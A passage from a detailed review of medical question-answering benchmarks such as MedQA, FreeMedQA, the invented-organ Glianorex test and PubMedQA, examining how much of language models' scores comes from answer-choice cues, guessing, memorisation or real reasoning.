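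The models may also have reasoned less in free response. Nananukul and Kejriwal write that only the choices differed between the two formats, but their token counts, which cover both the prompt and the answer, also differ widely. Qwen 3.5 9B used about 5,700 tokens per question with the choices and about 530 without them. It ran in reasoning mode in the multiple-choice part, and 530 tokens leave little room for reasoning in free response. MedGemma 27B used about 1,600 and 180, and most of the 180 must have been the question. Longer prompts may account for some of the difference, but the largest drops in score may still partly reflect a lack of written reasoning rather than a lack of choices.

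This can't be the whole explanation. Qwen 3.7 Plus used about 2,000 tokens per question in free response, compared with 2,600 in multiple choice, and still lost 24 points on MedQA. GPT-5.6 Luna used only about 490 in free response and lost the least.

### Questions chosen to work without choices

A fairer test uses only questions that someone can answer without seeing the choices. In *Understanding the limitations of medical reasoning in large language models*, Cai, Wang and colleagues at Amazon (2025) used 512 MedQA cases that an earlier team had selected for diagnostic reasoning. They removed the choices and asked each model to reason step by step to a diagnosis. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged whether that diagnosis matched the recorded one. They ran every model three times. The study mainly examined how models cope with altered cases, but the scores on the unaltered cases are useful here.

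Llama 3.1 8B scored 38.9% on these cases. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's test on all MedQA questions, it scored 67.5% with the choices and 35.1% in free response. Its free-response score was thus only about four points higher on diagnostic cases with written reasoning. The margin of error with 512 questions is also about four points, and the two studies used different judges. Still, if unsuitable stems or missing reasoning had caused most of the 32-point fall, the score should have recovered much more. Cai and colleagues didn't test the 512 cases with choices, so the fall on these cases is unknown. Llama 3.1 8B is also a weak model, so the result may not hold for better ones.

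*It is Too Many Options* (Singh, Alyakin and colleagues, 2025) introduced FreeMedQA, a benchmark of free-response medical questions, each paired with a multiple-choice version. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B scored 39.4 points lower on average without the answer choices. Newer models lost less on MedQA, 29 points, even though FreeMedQA's questions are meant for free response. Scores can therefore fall sharply even without questions like the one about the milk tooth.

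Singh and colleagues also tested people, whose scores fell by 22.3 points without the answer choices. This is the most useful comparison available because it shows how much harder the questions become for someone who learned medicine in the ordinary way. People's drop was more than half the size of the models' drop. The remaining 17 points suggest that these three models relied on the choices more than people did, although the size of a drop also depends on each group's starting score.

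Newer models may have closed much of this gap. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 18 points on MedQA in Nananukul and Kejriwal's test, fewer than the people in the FreeMedQA study. The two studies used different questions and marking, so this comparison can't establish that the best models now depend on choices no more than people do. Still, it makes it hard to treat a fall of about 20 points as a sign that a model has no real medical knowledge.

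### Choices without a question

The opposite experiment hides the stem and keeps the choices. A model with medical knowledge that uses no cues from the choices should then score about 25%, the rate for guessing among four. Singh and colleagues masked more and more of each stem. When the whole stem was masked, the three models averaged 6.7 points above chance, and GPT-4o scored 37.3%. Their free-response scores fell to nearly zero, as expected when there is no question to answer.

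Without seeing the question, GPT-4o picked the correct choice about 12 percentage points more often than it would have by guessing. It may have used cues in the wording, such as one choice being more detailed or three of them belonging together. It may also have inferred the question from the choices. If they are four antibiotics, for example, a sensible guess is the one that exam writers most often want students to know. Or it may have memorized the question from its training data. The experiment can't separate these explanations, so the 12 points can't be attributed to wording alone.

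Combining this result with the free-response scores allows a rough division of the mean MedQA score of 88.0%. The twelve models got 59.3% right unaided. On the other 40.7%, blind guessing would add 10.2 points. If the models could use the choices alone as well as GPT-4o did, that would add 5.0 more. The remainder is 13.5 points:

59.3 + 10.2 + 5.0 + 13.5 = 88.0

The models must have earned these last 13.5 points by using the stem and the choices together, or because the judge had rejected good free-response answers. Using both means comparing a few candidate answers with the findings, which doctors also do once they have a list of possible diagnoses. This breakdown combines results from old and new models and from two sets of questions, so each figure could easily be off by several points.

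Exam boards have long had ways of dealing with guessing. Balepur (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, argues that researchers should repair multiple-choice tests rather than abandon them, and recommends borrowing such scoring methods from education, along with rules for writing better questions. The traditional method with four choices deducts a third of a mark for each wrong answer. The corrected score is then

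corrected score = observed score − (1 − observed score) / 3

which is the guessing formula solved for *k*. Applied to the mean MedQA score, it turns 88.0% into 84.0%, still 25 points above the free-response score. A penalty of this kind removes the benefit of blind guessing, but most of the help that models get from choices is of other kinds. It may be more useful as a deterrent, if the test lets a model decline to answer and the prompt explains the penalty.

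### An organ that does not exist

A model might still remember the hidden part of a question. Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025) tried to rule out memory in *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?* by writing questions about the Glianorex, an organ they invented. No model could have learned its anatomy or diseases, so a model without the relevant textbook should score little better than chance unless it can use cues or general medical principles.

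A physician first wrote a short account of the organ, covering its discovery, anatomy, hormones, receptors, diseases and diagnostic tests. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded this account into a textbook of about 35,000 words. Each model drew up a table of contents, then wrote every subsection separately, with the physician's account and the table of contents in its prompt. The same model then wrote four-choice questions in the style of the USMLE from each subsection. Half of the prompts specified a randomly chosen age and sex for the patient, to vary the cases. Griot and colleagues shuffled the choices so that the correct one appeared equally often in each position. GPT-4 Turbo produced 264 questions and Claude produced 224, and the models translated them all into French.

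Two physicians, who had each passed at least one step of the USMLE in the previous five years, rated 100 of the English questions for quality and gave average ratings of 6.94 and 6.86 out of 7. They then answered the same questions without having seen the textbooks, and each got 27%, about what guessing would give. They said the questions were full of invented terms and often asked for facts they had no way of knowing.

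The models hadn't seen the textbooks either, but they averaged 63.8% (65.7% in English and 61.8% in French). Models that did better on MedQA also tended to do better on the English Glianorex questions, and MedQA scores accounted for about 60% of the variation between models. Griot and colleagues take this as a sign that progress on medical benchmarks comes partly from better pattern recognition. The correlation is weak evidence for that, because any generally more capable model would do better on both tests.

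In a further experiment, DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.1% with the full questions and 46.5% with the answer choices alone, so almost half of its advantage over guessing was available without the question. Asking it to reason step by step raised the full-question score only to 70.3%.

The model's written explanations mention some of the methods it may have used. In one, it reasoned that a highly specific answer is often correct in exams when the other choices are generic. In another, it chose the answer that looked most carefully constructed. It also assumed that an invented autoimmune disease would behave like real ones, which sometimes led to the right answer, and it made up facts about the organ's diagnostic tests. The choices it picked did not differ from the others in length by a statistically significant amount, so length was not the cue.

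The most serious objection to the experiment is that a language model wrote the questions. A model that writes a question from a textbook passage takes the correct choice from the passage but has to make up the three distractors. The correct choice may then be more specific or fit the stem more naturally, in ways that another language model can detect but a person would miss. The physicians' low scores don't rule this out, because they show only that any such cues didn't help two people who may not have been looking for them.

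To reduce this risk, Griot and colleagues had two different models write the questions, so that the result wouldn't depend on the habits of one, and had people check samples at each stage. But both models were trained on similar text, so they may share the relevant habits. When shown only the answer choices, DeepSeek-V3 scored 21 points above chance on Glianorex, compared with 12 for GPT-4o on FreeMedQA. These are different models, but the comparison suggests that the invented questions may have contained stronger cues than ordinary medical questions do.

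A correct answer about the Glianorex doesn't always come from a shortcut. A reader who learns that a gland produces too much of a hormone can sensibly choose a drug that blocks that hormone, even if the gland is imaginary. Two physicians should have been able to make such inferences too, and their scores suggest that few questions allowed them. But each physician answered only 100 questions, which gives a margin of error of about nine points, so a small benefit from medical reasoning could have gone undetected.

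The 64% score on an invented organ shows that language models can score far above chance, with no knowledge of the subject, on questions that look like good exam questions to doctors. It doesn't mean that 64% of MedQA can be solved without medical knowledge. Finding out how far the result applies to MedQA would require human examiners to write the questions. As another check, Griot and colleagues propose asking about clinical findings published after a model's training ended. These questions would have real medical content that the model could not have memorised.

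## Do models keep their answers when a question is altered?

Researchers can also keep all the choices and alter something else, such as their order, the name of a drug or a fact about the patient. If the medical content stays the same but the model's answer changes, something other than that content must have influenced at least one of the two answers. If the alteration changes which answer is correct, the model's answer should change too.

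The first inference holds only if the altered question is still the same task for someone who knows the medicine. The 2026 frontier models pass the mildest tests, which change only the order of the choices. They do worse when the correct answer is missing from the list, but those tests also require a model to decide when to reject every choice, and scores depend heavily on how the test format allows for this.

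### Reordered choices

In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) gave four models the first 100 questions of MedQA's test split, once with the choices in their original order and once with them shuffled. Claude Opus 4.8 got 92 right both times and Gemini 3.5 Flash got 96 both times. Grok 4.3 went from 96 to 95, and GPT-5.5 rose from 94 to 98. On a set of 300 questions, no model's score changed by more than 0.7 points. These models don't depend on the correct answer's position in the list. They could still depend on its wording, since a model that has memorised the text of the correct choice can find it in any position.

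Older and smaller models keep their answers less often. Wen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Context Matching is not Reasoning*, tested eight models on four sets of exam questions, including MedQA, and took each model's majority answer from five attempts. For the five larger models, they then altered a sample of 100 questions that all five had answered correctly. For the three smaller models, they altered questions that all eight had answered correctly. They defined a model's consistency as the share of its answers that stayed correct after an alteration.

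When Wen and colleagues shuffled the answer choices, most of the larger models kept their answers, but the small ones changed many of theirs. A harder version had 26 choices, the extra ones taken from other MedQA questions. On this version, the larger models without reasoning training became somewhat less consistent, and the small models again became far less so. Wen and colleagues conclude that the small models had memorised answers and repeated them without adapting to the new list.

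Guessing could produce part of the same result. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the small models, scored 55% on their MedQA questions. By the formula for blind guessing, it knew about 40% of the answers and guessed another 15% correctly. Those lucky guesses count as correct answers at the start, but only about a quarter of them would survive a reshuffle. Its expected consistency would then be

(40 + 15/4) / 55 ≈ 80%

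without any memorising. The true effect should be smaller here, because questions that all eight models got right are relatively easy and need less luck.

*ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) set a much stricter standard, counting a question towards its main reliability score only if a model got all seven versions of it right. The test used 1,259 MedQA questions, each in its original form and six altered ones. Each altered version put the correct answer at D, removed the letters from the choices, replaced the letters with Roman numerals, required the three incorrect choices, replaced the correct answer with "None of the provided options", or removed the choices altogether. Models with high ordinary scores did much worse on the reliability score, and medical training didn't make them more reliable.

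Part of that fall comes from counting a question only if the model gets all seven versions right. A model that scores 95% on each version, with independent errors, would get about 70% (0.95⁷) of the questions right in all seven. The combined score also can't exceed the score on the hardest version, so a model that had trouble only with free response would look unreliable in general, even if changing the letters or order of the options never affected its answers.

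### Brand names and generic names

Patients often say "Tylenol" where an exam says "acetaminophen". *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2024) replaced generic drug names with brand names in MedQA and MedMCQA. Two physicians reviewed the altered questions and removed those in which a replacement had introduced an error or ambiguity. That left 378 MedQA questions with 816 replacements and 348 MedMCQA questions with 626 replacements.

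Accuracy fell by 4% on average. Llama 3 70B dropped from 76.6% to 69.7%, while the commercial models generally lost less. In a separate multiple-choice test, the larger models matched brand and generic names correctly more than 97% of the time. Gallifant and colleagues infer that the models knew the names but may have relied on memorised text instead of reasoning about the drugs.

This alteration comes close to leaving the medicine alone, because the patient, the drug and the choices all stay the same. But 97% isn't quite high enough for the inference. The MedQA questions had about 2.2 replacements each. If a model fails to recognise 3% of the names, the share of questions with at least one unfamiliar name is

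1 − 0.97^2.2 ≈ 6%

The real share may be lower, because one drug can appear several times in a question and a model can sometimes answer without recognising every drug. But gaps in vocabulary could still explain much of a drop this size.

A generic name can also contain a clue that the brand name lacks. The ending -olol, for example, marks a beta blocker, so a reader who knows nothing else about propranolol can still tell what kind of drug it is, but couldn't tell from its brand name, Inderal. Ai2's *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026) examines Olmo 3, an open model whose training data researchers can inspect. The model showed little sign of drug-specific knowledge for 51% to 59% of the drugs tested, and seemed to rely on parts of the name for another 12% to 18%. Medical students learn these endings too, and it is legitimate to infer a drug's class from them. But this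 is a poor substitute for knowing the drug's particular dangers, and relying on the ending could explain why accuracy falls when a brand name replaces the generic one.

Gallifant and colleagues didn't test doctors on the altered questions, so it's unclear how much unfamiliar brand names would lower a person's score.

### True or false?

In their second setting, Wen and colleagues turned each question into a true-or-false one. The prompt proposed an answer, and the model had to accept or reject it. The model saw the other choices in one version but only the proposed answer in the other.

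The larger models, except Qwen 2.5 32B, still accepted the correct answer when the other choices were visible. When those choices were removed, OpenAI's o1 and QwQ-32B, a version of Qwen 2.5 32B with reasoning training, rejected many correct answers but remained fairly good at rejecting false ones. Llama 3.3 70B and its reasoning version instead accepted many false answers.

These opposite errors suggest that the models differ in how readily they say "true", which has little to do with medical knowledge. The alteration also changes the task. A MedQA question usually asks for the most likely diagnosis or the best next step, and a test-taker who can't see the alternatives has to imagine them to judge whether the proposed answer is best.

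The small models did better on true-or-false questions than on questions with shuffled choices. Wen and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had the knowledge but fell back on memorised answers in the familiar format. A simpler explanation is that a guesser gets half of true-or-false questions right, but only a quarter of questions with four choices and about 4% of those with 26.

Three of the reasoning models were built from other models in the study, so each could be compared directly with its original. Reasoning training usually made answers more consistent, but it made no difference to the small models when the choices were shuffled. In the true-or-false and missing-answer tests, it reduced consistency when Wen and colleagues removed the other choices or the option to answer "none". They suggest that a model's written reasoning reinforces itself, so an early mistake shapes everything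 after it. They didn't test this explanation, but it would fit the experiment by Thapa and colleagues in which a wrong opening sentence halved a medical model's score.

### Replacing the correct answer with "none of the other answers"

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) report the best-known test of this kind in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They replaced the correct choice with "None of the other answers", which then became the correct choice, an alteration known as NOTA substitution. For the man with painful urination, the choices would be "None of the other answers", lupus, tuberculosis and syphilis. A doctor who suspects chlamydia or gonorrhoea should pick the first.

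Bedi and colleagues altered 100 MedQA questions to make "none" the correct answer, and kept the 68 for which a clinician confirmed that it was. Six models, prompted to reason step by step, answered the original and altered versions of each question.

| Model | Original | With NOTA substitution | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 of 68 | 57 of 68 | 9 points |
| o3-mini | 65 of 68 | 54 of 68 | 16 points |
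| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 of 68 | 42 of 68 | 26 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 of 68 | 40 of 68 | 34 points |
| GPT-4o | 58 of 68 | 33 of 68 | 37 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 of 68 | 29 of 68 | 38 points |

(The running text of the paper assigns three of these drops to different models. The counts above follow its table.)

Scores drop by 27 points on average, and the two models with reasoning training, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lose the least. Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons should keep its score, because both versions of a question require the same clinical reasoning. They read the drop as a sign of pattern matching.

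The sample is small, but most of the drops are far too large to be due to chance. DeepSeek-R1's drop is less certain. If six of its answers went from right to wrong and none went the other way, chance alone would produce a result that lopsided about 3% of the time. If seven went from right to wrong and one went the other way, the figure would be 7%. The published margins of error don't settle this, because Bedi and colleagues seem to have calculated them for 74 questions instead of 68. All the limits are multiples of 1/74.

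A more serious problem is that MedQA asks for the best of the available choices. Dolan (2025), in *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions*, describes the paper's example of a newborn whose foot turns inward, for which the original answer is "Reassurance". With that choice removed, "none" is right only if every remaining step would be a mistake. In many questions the second-best step is still reasonable, and it becomes the best available when the best is removed. This may be why the one clinician who checked the 100 questions rejected 32 of them. A second clinician might have rejected more. On any unsuitable question that remained, a model lost a mark for a defensible answer.

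A model can choose among four answers just by ranking them, but rejecting them all also depends on how unlikely the best one must be before the model picks "none". Two models with identical medical knowledge could have different thresholds and get very different scores.

Like the free-response tests, NOTA substitution may mostly measure how much a model depends on recognising the correct answer. A model that recognises a rare diagnosis when it sees it, but wouldn't have thought of it unaided, will get the original question right and the altered one wrong. Nananukul and Kejriwal's models lost 29 points on MedQA when the choices were removed, close to the 27 points lost here. The models and questions differ, but in both experiments the model no longer sees the correct answer. Recognition differs from pattern matching as Bedi and colleagues mean it, because comparing a visible diagnosis with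 the findings can involve real inference.

NOTA substitution also does not reliably expose memorised answers. A model that has memorised the original answer could choose "none" because that answer is missing from the options.

Bedi and colleagues didn't test any people, so their results don't show how much harder the altered questions are for someone who knows the medicine. Wen and colleagues expected people to do well on their similar test, but they didn't measure this either. They also thought that adding "none of the above" to an intact list of answers would confuse many people because of habits learned in exams.

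### How often is "none" the wrong answer?

In Bedi and colleagues' altered questions, "none" was always the correct answer, so a model could have scored 100% by picking it every time without reading the questions. A fair test also needs questions where "none" is wrong.

*Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) added "None of the above" as a choice in 70 diagnostic cases. The correct diagnosis was missing from the other choices in 18 cases and present in 52.

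| Model | Chose "none" when the diagnosis was missing | Chose "none" when it was listed |
|---|---|---|
| Laya | 9 of 18 | 32 of 52 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4 of 18 | 0 of 52 |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 3 of 18 | 2 of 52 |

Laya chose "none" slightly more often when the right diagnosis was on the list than when it was missing, so it could not tell the two situations apart, even though it would rank best of the three on the 18 cases alone. GPT-6 Luna rarely chose "none" but was always right when it did. With only 18 cases, its true rate of choosing "none" could be anywhere from about 10% to 45%, but the result makes it hard to argue that the newest models have stopped picking from lists that lack the answer.

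Extra choices can also affect scores on questions that still have a correct answer. GPT-6 Sol got 40 of the 52 cases right with the original choices and 43 with "none" added. The three-case difference could be chance, but it shows why a test should also track the unaltered questions.

### The same models under different rules

Afrasyab's 2026 study repeated the NOTA test on newer models. It replaced the correct choice in the same 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers is correct". Claude Opus 4.8 picked a wrong medical answer on 18 of them, GPT-5.5 on 12, Grok 4.3 on 11 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on 6. On 300 questions, the models did so 8% to 16% of the time. The four models scored an average of six points lower than on the ordinary questions, compared with 27 points lower for the models of early 2025.

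The two tests aren't equivalent, however. Afrasyab told the models in the prompt that one option might indicate that the answer wasn't listed, and to choose it if appropriate. The study also kept all 100 questions, including unsuitable ones. The check by Bedi and colleagues suggests that about a third of MedQA questions are unsuitable. If so, "none" is the right answer to only about 68 of the 100, yet these models chose it for 82 to 94, so they must sometimes have rejected a choice that a clinician would accept. Some of the improvement since 2025 may therefore come from the hint.

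*Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) reports much worse results without a "none" option. The researchers removed the correct answer from 250 MedQA questions and mixed these with 250 intact ones. They asked for the best answer but let the models leave their choice blank. Five models still chose an answer for between 55% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 81% (Claude Opus 4.7) of the questions that had no correct option.

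A second prompt told the models to abstain unless they were highly confident that one option was clearly correct. The average rate fell from about 70% to 48%. Grok 3 fell from 75% to 29%, but it also got fewer of the intact questions right. The other four models also improved substantially, and their accuracy on intact questions dropped by only about one point, averaged over MedQA and a set of African exam questions.

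Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning*, built MetaMedQA by altering MedQA questions and adding others that a model shouldn't be able to answer. Along with the medical choices, the model can answer "none of the above" or that it doesn't know. All twelve models that Griot and colleagues tested often gave confident answers when the correct one was missing. In a later run with newer models, *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 recognised that the correct answer was missing 67.8% of the time, compared with 19.1% for the much smaller GPT-4.1 nano.

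Two models or near relatives appear in several of these tests, which shows how much the rules matter:

| Model | How it could reject the choices | Rejected them when the correct answer was missing |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | "None" on the list, questions checked by a clinician | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Permission to abstain | 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Instruction to abstain unless highly confident | 47% |
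| GPT-5.5 | "None" on the list and a hint in the prompt | 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | "None" and "I don't know" on the list | 68% |
| GPT-5.4 | Permission to abstain | 36% |
| GPT-5.4 | Instruction to abstain unless highly confident | 58% |

Unsuitable questions can't explain the gap for DeepSeek-R1. Even if only 68% of the questions used by Handler and colleagues were suitable, and the model rejected the choices only on those, it would have done so on only about a third of them. Wen and colleagues saw a similar effect within one experiment, where all the models lost consistency when "None of the above" replaced the correct choice. When Wen and colleagues instead removed that option and put the same instruction in the prompt, most models kept fewer than 40% of their correct answers.

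DeepSeek-R1 had the same medical knowledge in both tests, so its low rate when it was merely permitted to abstain probably reflects a habit of choosing something from any list. That habit matters in practice because a doctor might give a model a list of suspected diagnoses that doesn't include the right one. A single NOTA score can't show how much of the failure comes from this habit and how much from weak reasoning.

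### Missing information and invented facts

A question can also be unanswerable because it lacks the necessary information. Afrasyab deleted the patient's story from each MedQA question, kept the final question and choices, and added the choice "There is not enough information to answer this question". The four models still picked a medical answer in 10% to 20% of cases. They may have used cues in the choices or remembered the original question.

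On MedMCQA, the same procedure gave rates of 86% to 92%. Afrasyab treats these high rates as an artefact. MedMCQA questions are short and often have no patient's story to delete, so most could still be answered. A program that alters questions automatically can easily produce some that are meant to be unanswerable but still have good answers.

MetaMedQA includes questions about invented content, such as the fictional organ Glianorex. The correct response to these questions is to admit not knowing, so the kind of guess that earned marks on the original Glianorex questions counts as an error. Under normal exam rules, guessing is sensible because a wrong answer loses no more marks than a blank. A model's guess may therefore reflect those rules rather than a failure to detect that the organ is unfamiliar.

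GPT-5.5 identified 56.2% of the unanswerable questions in MetaMedQA, compared with 25.9% for GPT-4.1 nano. GPT-5.5's average stated confidence was 91.2% and its accuracy was 84.9%, while GPT-4.1 nano's confidence was 79.7% and its accuracy only 56.4%. When a correct and an incorrect answer are picked at random, GPT-5.5's stated confidence is higher for the correct one about 82% of the time, compared with 58% for GPT-4.1 nano, which is not far above the 50% expected by chance.

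GPT-5.5's confidence is informative. Griot and colleagues' conclusion that language models lack essential metacognition, the ability to judge what they know, is therefore too sweeping for this model. GPT-5.5 still missed almost half of the unanswerable questions, and it was highly confident in many of its wrong answers.

### Questions that set a trap

*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents 100 new questions in which habit leads to the wrong answer. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar problem brings to mind a familiar method that keeps people from seeing a better one.

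One question describes a patient who has no brain and takes an anticoagulant, a drug that makes bleeding more likely. Exam questions often pair anticoagulants with bleeding in the brain, which is impossible in this patient. In another question, the first thing to do for a patient who appears to be unconscious is to try to wake them. A third asks about an unreliable blood pressure reading from an amputated limb. OpenAI's o1 proposed measuring the pressure on the forehead with a specialised cuff, but no such cuff exists. In 53 of the questions, the model could choose to seek more information before acting.

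Five physicians averaged 66%. The best models were DeepSeek-R1 with 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 50% each, and o1 with 48%. Random guessing would have given less than 20%. Three medical models scored close to zero because their answers were off-topic, so their scores are little evidence of what they know about medicine.

These questions give better evidence about inference than ordinary MedQA questions, because common associations favour the wrong answer. A model that only followed those associations should have done very badly, but DeepSeek-R1 got about half of the questions right. Kim and colleagues stress how often the models failed, but this score is also evidence that DeepSeek-R1 could use an unusual fact to override a familiar pattern.

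The comparison with physicians may exaggerate the models' rigidity. Kim and colleagues put ordinary exam questions from MMLU in the models' prompts as worked examples, and a run of ordinary problems before an unusual one is a classic way to produce the Einstellung effect in people. The models also answered each trick question separately, whereas a physician who works through 100 of them within two hours will probably notice that the obvious answer is often wrong.

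The answer key is another possible source of error. On each of 20 questions, most of the physicians gave an answer that the key marks wrong. The physicians averaged 36% on these questions and DeepSeek-R1 scored 51%. Kim and colleagues argue that the questions are sound, because flawed ones would have made the model's answers vary between runs, and they usually did not. This is good evidence that the questions are not ambiguous, but it does little to rule out wrong keys. If a key is wrong, the physicians and the model should both disagree with it, as they did on eight questions. Kim and colleagues inspected these eight and found no systematic flaws.

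Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that the questions measure the Einstellung effect in particular. There were no matching questions without the trap, so a wrong answer could also come from a gap in knowledge. They also acknowledge that cases like those in the questions are unlikely in practice. The newest models tested date from around the end of 2024, and they leave open whether newer reasoning models can overcome the effect.

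### Which alterations isolate reasoning?

An alteration tests reasoning alone if it requires no new skill and a memorised answer no longer works. The new trap questions come closest to meeting both conditions, while brand names, true-or-false questions and NOTA substitution meet neither.

| Alteration | New skill required | Would a memorised answer help? |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled choices | None | Yes |
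| Brand names | Knowing the brand names | Yes |
| True or false, without the other choices | Judging an answer without its rivals | Yes |
| Correct answer replaced by "none" | Deciding when to reject every choice | Yes, if the model notices that it is missing |
| Patient's story removed | Recognising that information is missing | No, it leads to the wrong answer |
| New trap questions | Sometimes, deciding to ask for more information | No |

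Shuffling the choices can expose a crude dependence on position, but passing this test isn't evidence of reasoning. Substituting "none of the above" for a choice is a useful test if "none" is sometimes wrong and every model gets the same prompt. However, its scores don't measure the share of MedQA answers that came from reasoning.

A better test would change one decisive fact so that another choice already on the list becomes correct. The driver with a bruised abdomen should have a CT scan because his blood pressure and pulse are normal. If his blood pressure were dangerously low, a bedside ultrasound would be the better choice. The format and choices stay the same, but a model that repeats the memorised answer gets the question wrong. A second version could change a fact that doesn't matter, such as the colour of the car, to check that the model doesn't change its answer whenever a detail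 is unfamiliar. Doctors would need to answer both versions too, since changing one number can also make a question harder.

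## What does PubMedQA test?

PubMedQA mainly tests whether a model can infer a study's conclusion from its reported results. This takes much less medical knowledge than MedQA does. Scores have hardly moved since 2023, when GPT-4 got 81.2%. The best of fourteen models tested in September 2026 got 81.6%.

### How the questions got their labels

Qiao Jin and colleagues found about 760,000 articles in PubMed, the main database of biomedical papers, whose titles are questions. About 120,000 of these have abstracts divided into parts such as methods, results and conclusions, which made the conclusion easy to remove. The team couldn't use about half of the titles they checked because the questions couldn't be answered with yes, no or maybe.

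| Part of the dataset | Questions | Source of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled | 1,000 | Two medical students |
| Unlabelled | 61,200 | None |
| Artificial | 211,300 | A simple program |

Published scores are based on 500 of the labelled questions, and the other 500 are for training and tuning. The artificial questions are only for training. A program made them by turning titles that state a finding into questions. It set the answer to "no" if the title contained a negation and "yes" otherwise. The answer is "yes" for 92.8% of them.

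For the labelled part, one student read the title and the whole abstract, including the conclusion, and chose yes, no or maybe. The other student did the same without the conclusion. If they chose the same answer, it became the label. If not, they discussed the question, and the team dropped it if they still couldn't agree. Of the labels, 55.2% were "yes", 33.8% "no" and 11.0% "maybe".

The often-quoted human score of 78% comes from this procedure. It is the share of test questions on which the student who did not see the paper's conclusion initially chose the final label. The student who saw the conclusion scored 90.4%. The 78% is one medical student's result, although Liévin and colleagues list it as an expert score and Nananukul and Kejriwal repeat it. The score is probably higher because the student also helped settle the labels and because the most disputed questions had been removed.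 However, Jin and colleagues regard it as a lower bound, because several people answering together usually do better than one.

The two scores also show how often the students disagreed. Whenever they agreed, both were right by definition, so every error is a question on which they had disagreed. If the final label was always one of their two answers, the share of disagreements was

(100 − 78.0) + (100 − 90.4) = 31.6%

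The two students therefore initially disagreed on almost a third of the test questions. The share would be somewhat lower if they sometimes settled on an answer that neither had chosen. In about 70% of these disagreements, the final label matched the answer of the student who had read the conclusion.

Jin and colleagues estimate that as few as 1% of the labels are wrong. They multiply the two students' error rates and halve the result, which assumes that the students made mistakes independently. But two people with similar training could easily misread the same abstract in the same way. The error rates also come from comparing the students' answers with the labels, so they are weak evidence of how many labels are wrong.

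### One item, step by step

To answer the question about statins and atrial fibrillation, a model has to interpret an abstract describing 221 patients who had coronary bypass surgery at one hospital between 2004 and 2007. Afterwards, 26% of them developed this irregular heartbeat, including 16% of those on statins and 33% of the others. The difference between the two groups has a *p*-value of 0.005, which means that a difference this large would rarely arise by chance if statins had no effect.

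To answer, a model must find the outcome that the title asks about, compare the two groups, and check the direction and statistical significance of the difference. It must then express the result as "yes", "no" or "maybe". The hidden conclusion is that statin therapy "seems to reduce" atrial fibrillation, and the label is "yes".

A careful reader could answer this question correctly without knowing what a statin is, because the abstract states that the rate was "significantly lower" in the statin group. Jin and colleagues examined 200 labelled questions and found that 75.5% of the abstracts described their statistics in words like this. Another 21% gave only the numbers, so the reader has to do more of the interpretation.

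A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a statin before surgery would also need to know whether the patients on statins differed from the others in ways that affect the heart, whether other studies found no benefit, and whether the drug is suitable for this patient. The PubMedQA label doesn't depend on any of this, and would still be "yes" if a large trial later found that statins don't help.

Under the labelling rules, the students were to answer "yes" if the study found a significant difference and "no" if it didn't. But a small study can miss a real effect, so "we can't tell" is often a better scientific answer than "no". They were to answer "maybe" only for mixed results, such as a treatment that works under some conditions and fails under others, or a question about several treatments of which only some work. Jin and colleagues chose this narrow definition because "maybe" could otherwise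 answer almost any research question. A model that isn't given the rules may answer "maybe" when the evidence is weak and be marked wrong, even though its answer is sensibly cautious.

About a quarter of the sampled questions ask whether a treatment is good or necessary. One is "Should circumcision be performed in childhood?" Parents and doctors would weigh many studies and their own values to answer it, but in PubMedQA the answer depends on one abstract. Jin and colleagues suggest the dataset could help with evidence-based medicine, in which doctors base decisions on good studies. Reading a single study correctly is an early step in that work.

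### What can a model score without reading properly?

Always answering "yes" gives 55.2%, which is more than twice the score for guessing on four-choice MedQA questions. Macro-F1 exposes this strategy. The F1 score for "yes" would be

2 × 0.552 × 1 / (0.552 + 1) ≈ 71%

and the scores for "no" and "maybe" would be zero, for an average of about 24%. Nananukul and Kejriwal report only accuracy, as many others do, so their readers have to remember that the scale effectively starts at 55%.

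Titles can also hint at the answer, though the hint is sometimes wrong. *MedCite* (2025) quotes the title "Is anorectal endosonography valuable?" An author who asks this has probably found that the ultrasound examination is valuable, and the label is "yes". Another title asks whether the Barthel index, a score for how well patients manage daily activities, is adequate "alone" as a measure of outcome after a stroke. The word "alone" suggests "no", but the label is "yes".

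Word statistics from the questions and abstracts don't help much. A simple classifier that Jin and colleagues trained on them never scored above 57.6%. BioBERT, an early language model for biomedical text, reached 68.1% after several rounds of training on all three parts of the dataset, but about 57% when trained on only the labelled questions.

### Results without the abstract

Hiding the abstract measures these shortcuts more directly. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, did this in MIRAGE, a collection of five medical question sets. Their version, PubMedQA*, has the same 500 test questions but leaves out the abstracts. They tested each model once with only the title and once with the title plus 32 passages that a search system had found in a large medical collection.

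| Model | Title only | With search results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 39.6% | 70.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 36.0% | 67.4% |
| Mixtral | 35.2% | 67.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 42.2% | 50.4% |
| Meditron 70B | 53.4% | 56.4% |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | 55.8% | 56.0% |
| Always "yes" | 55.2% | 55.2% |

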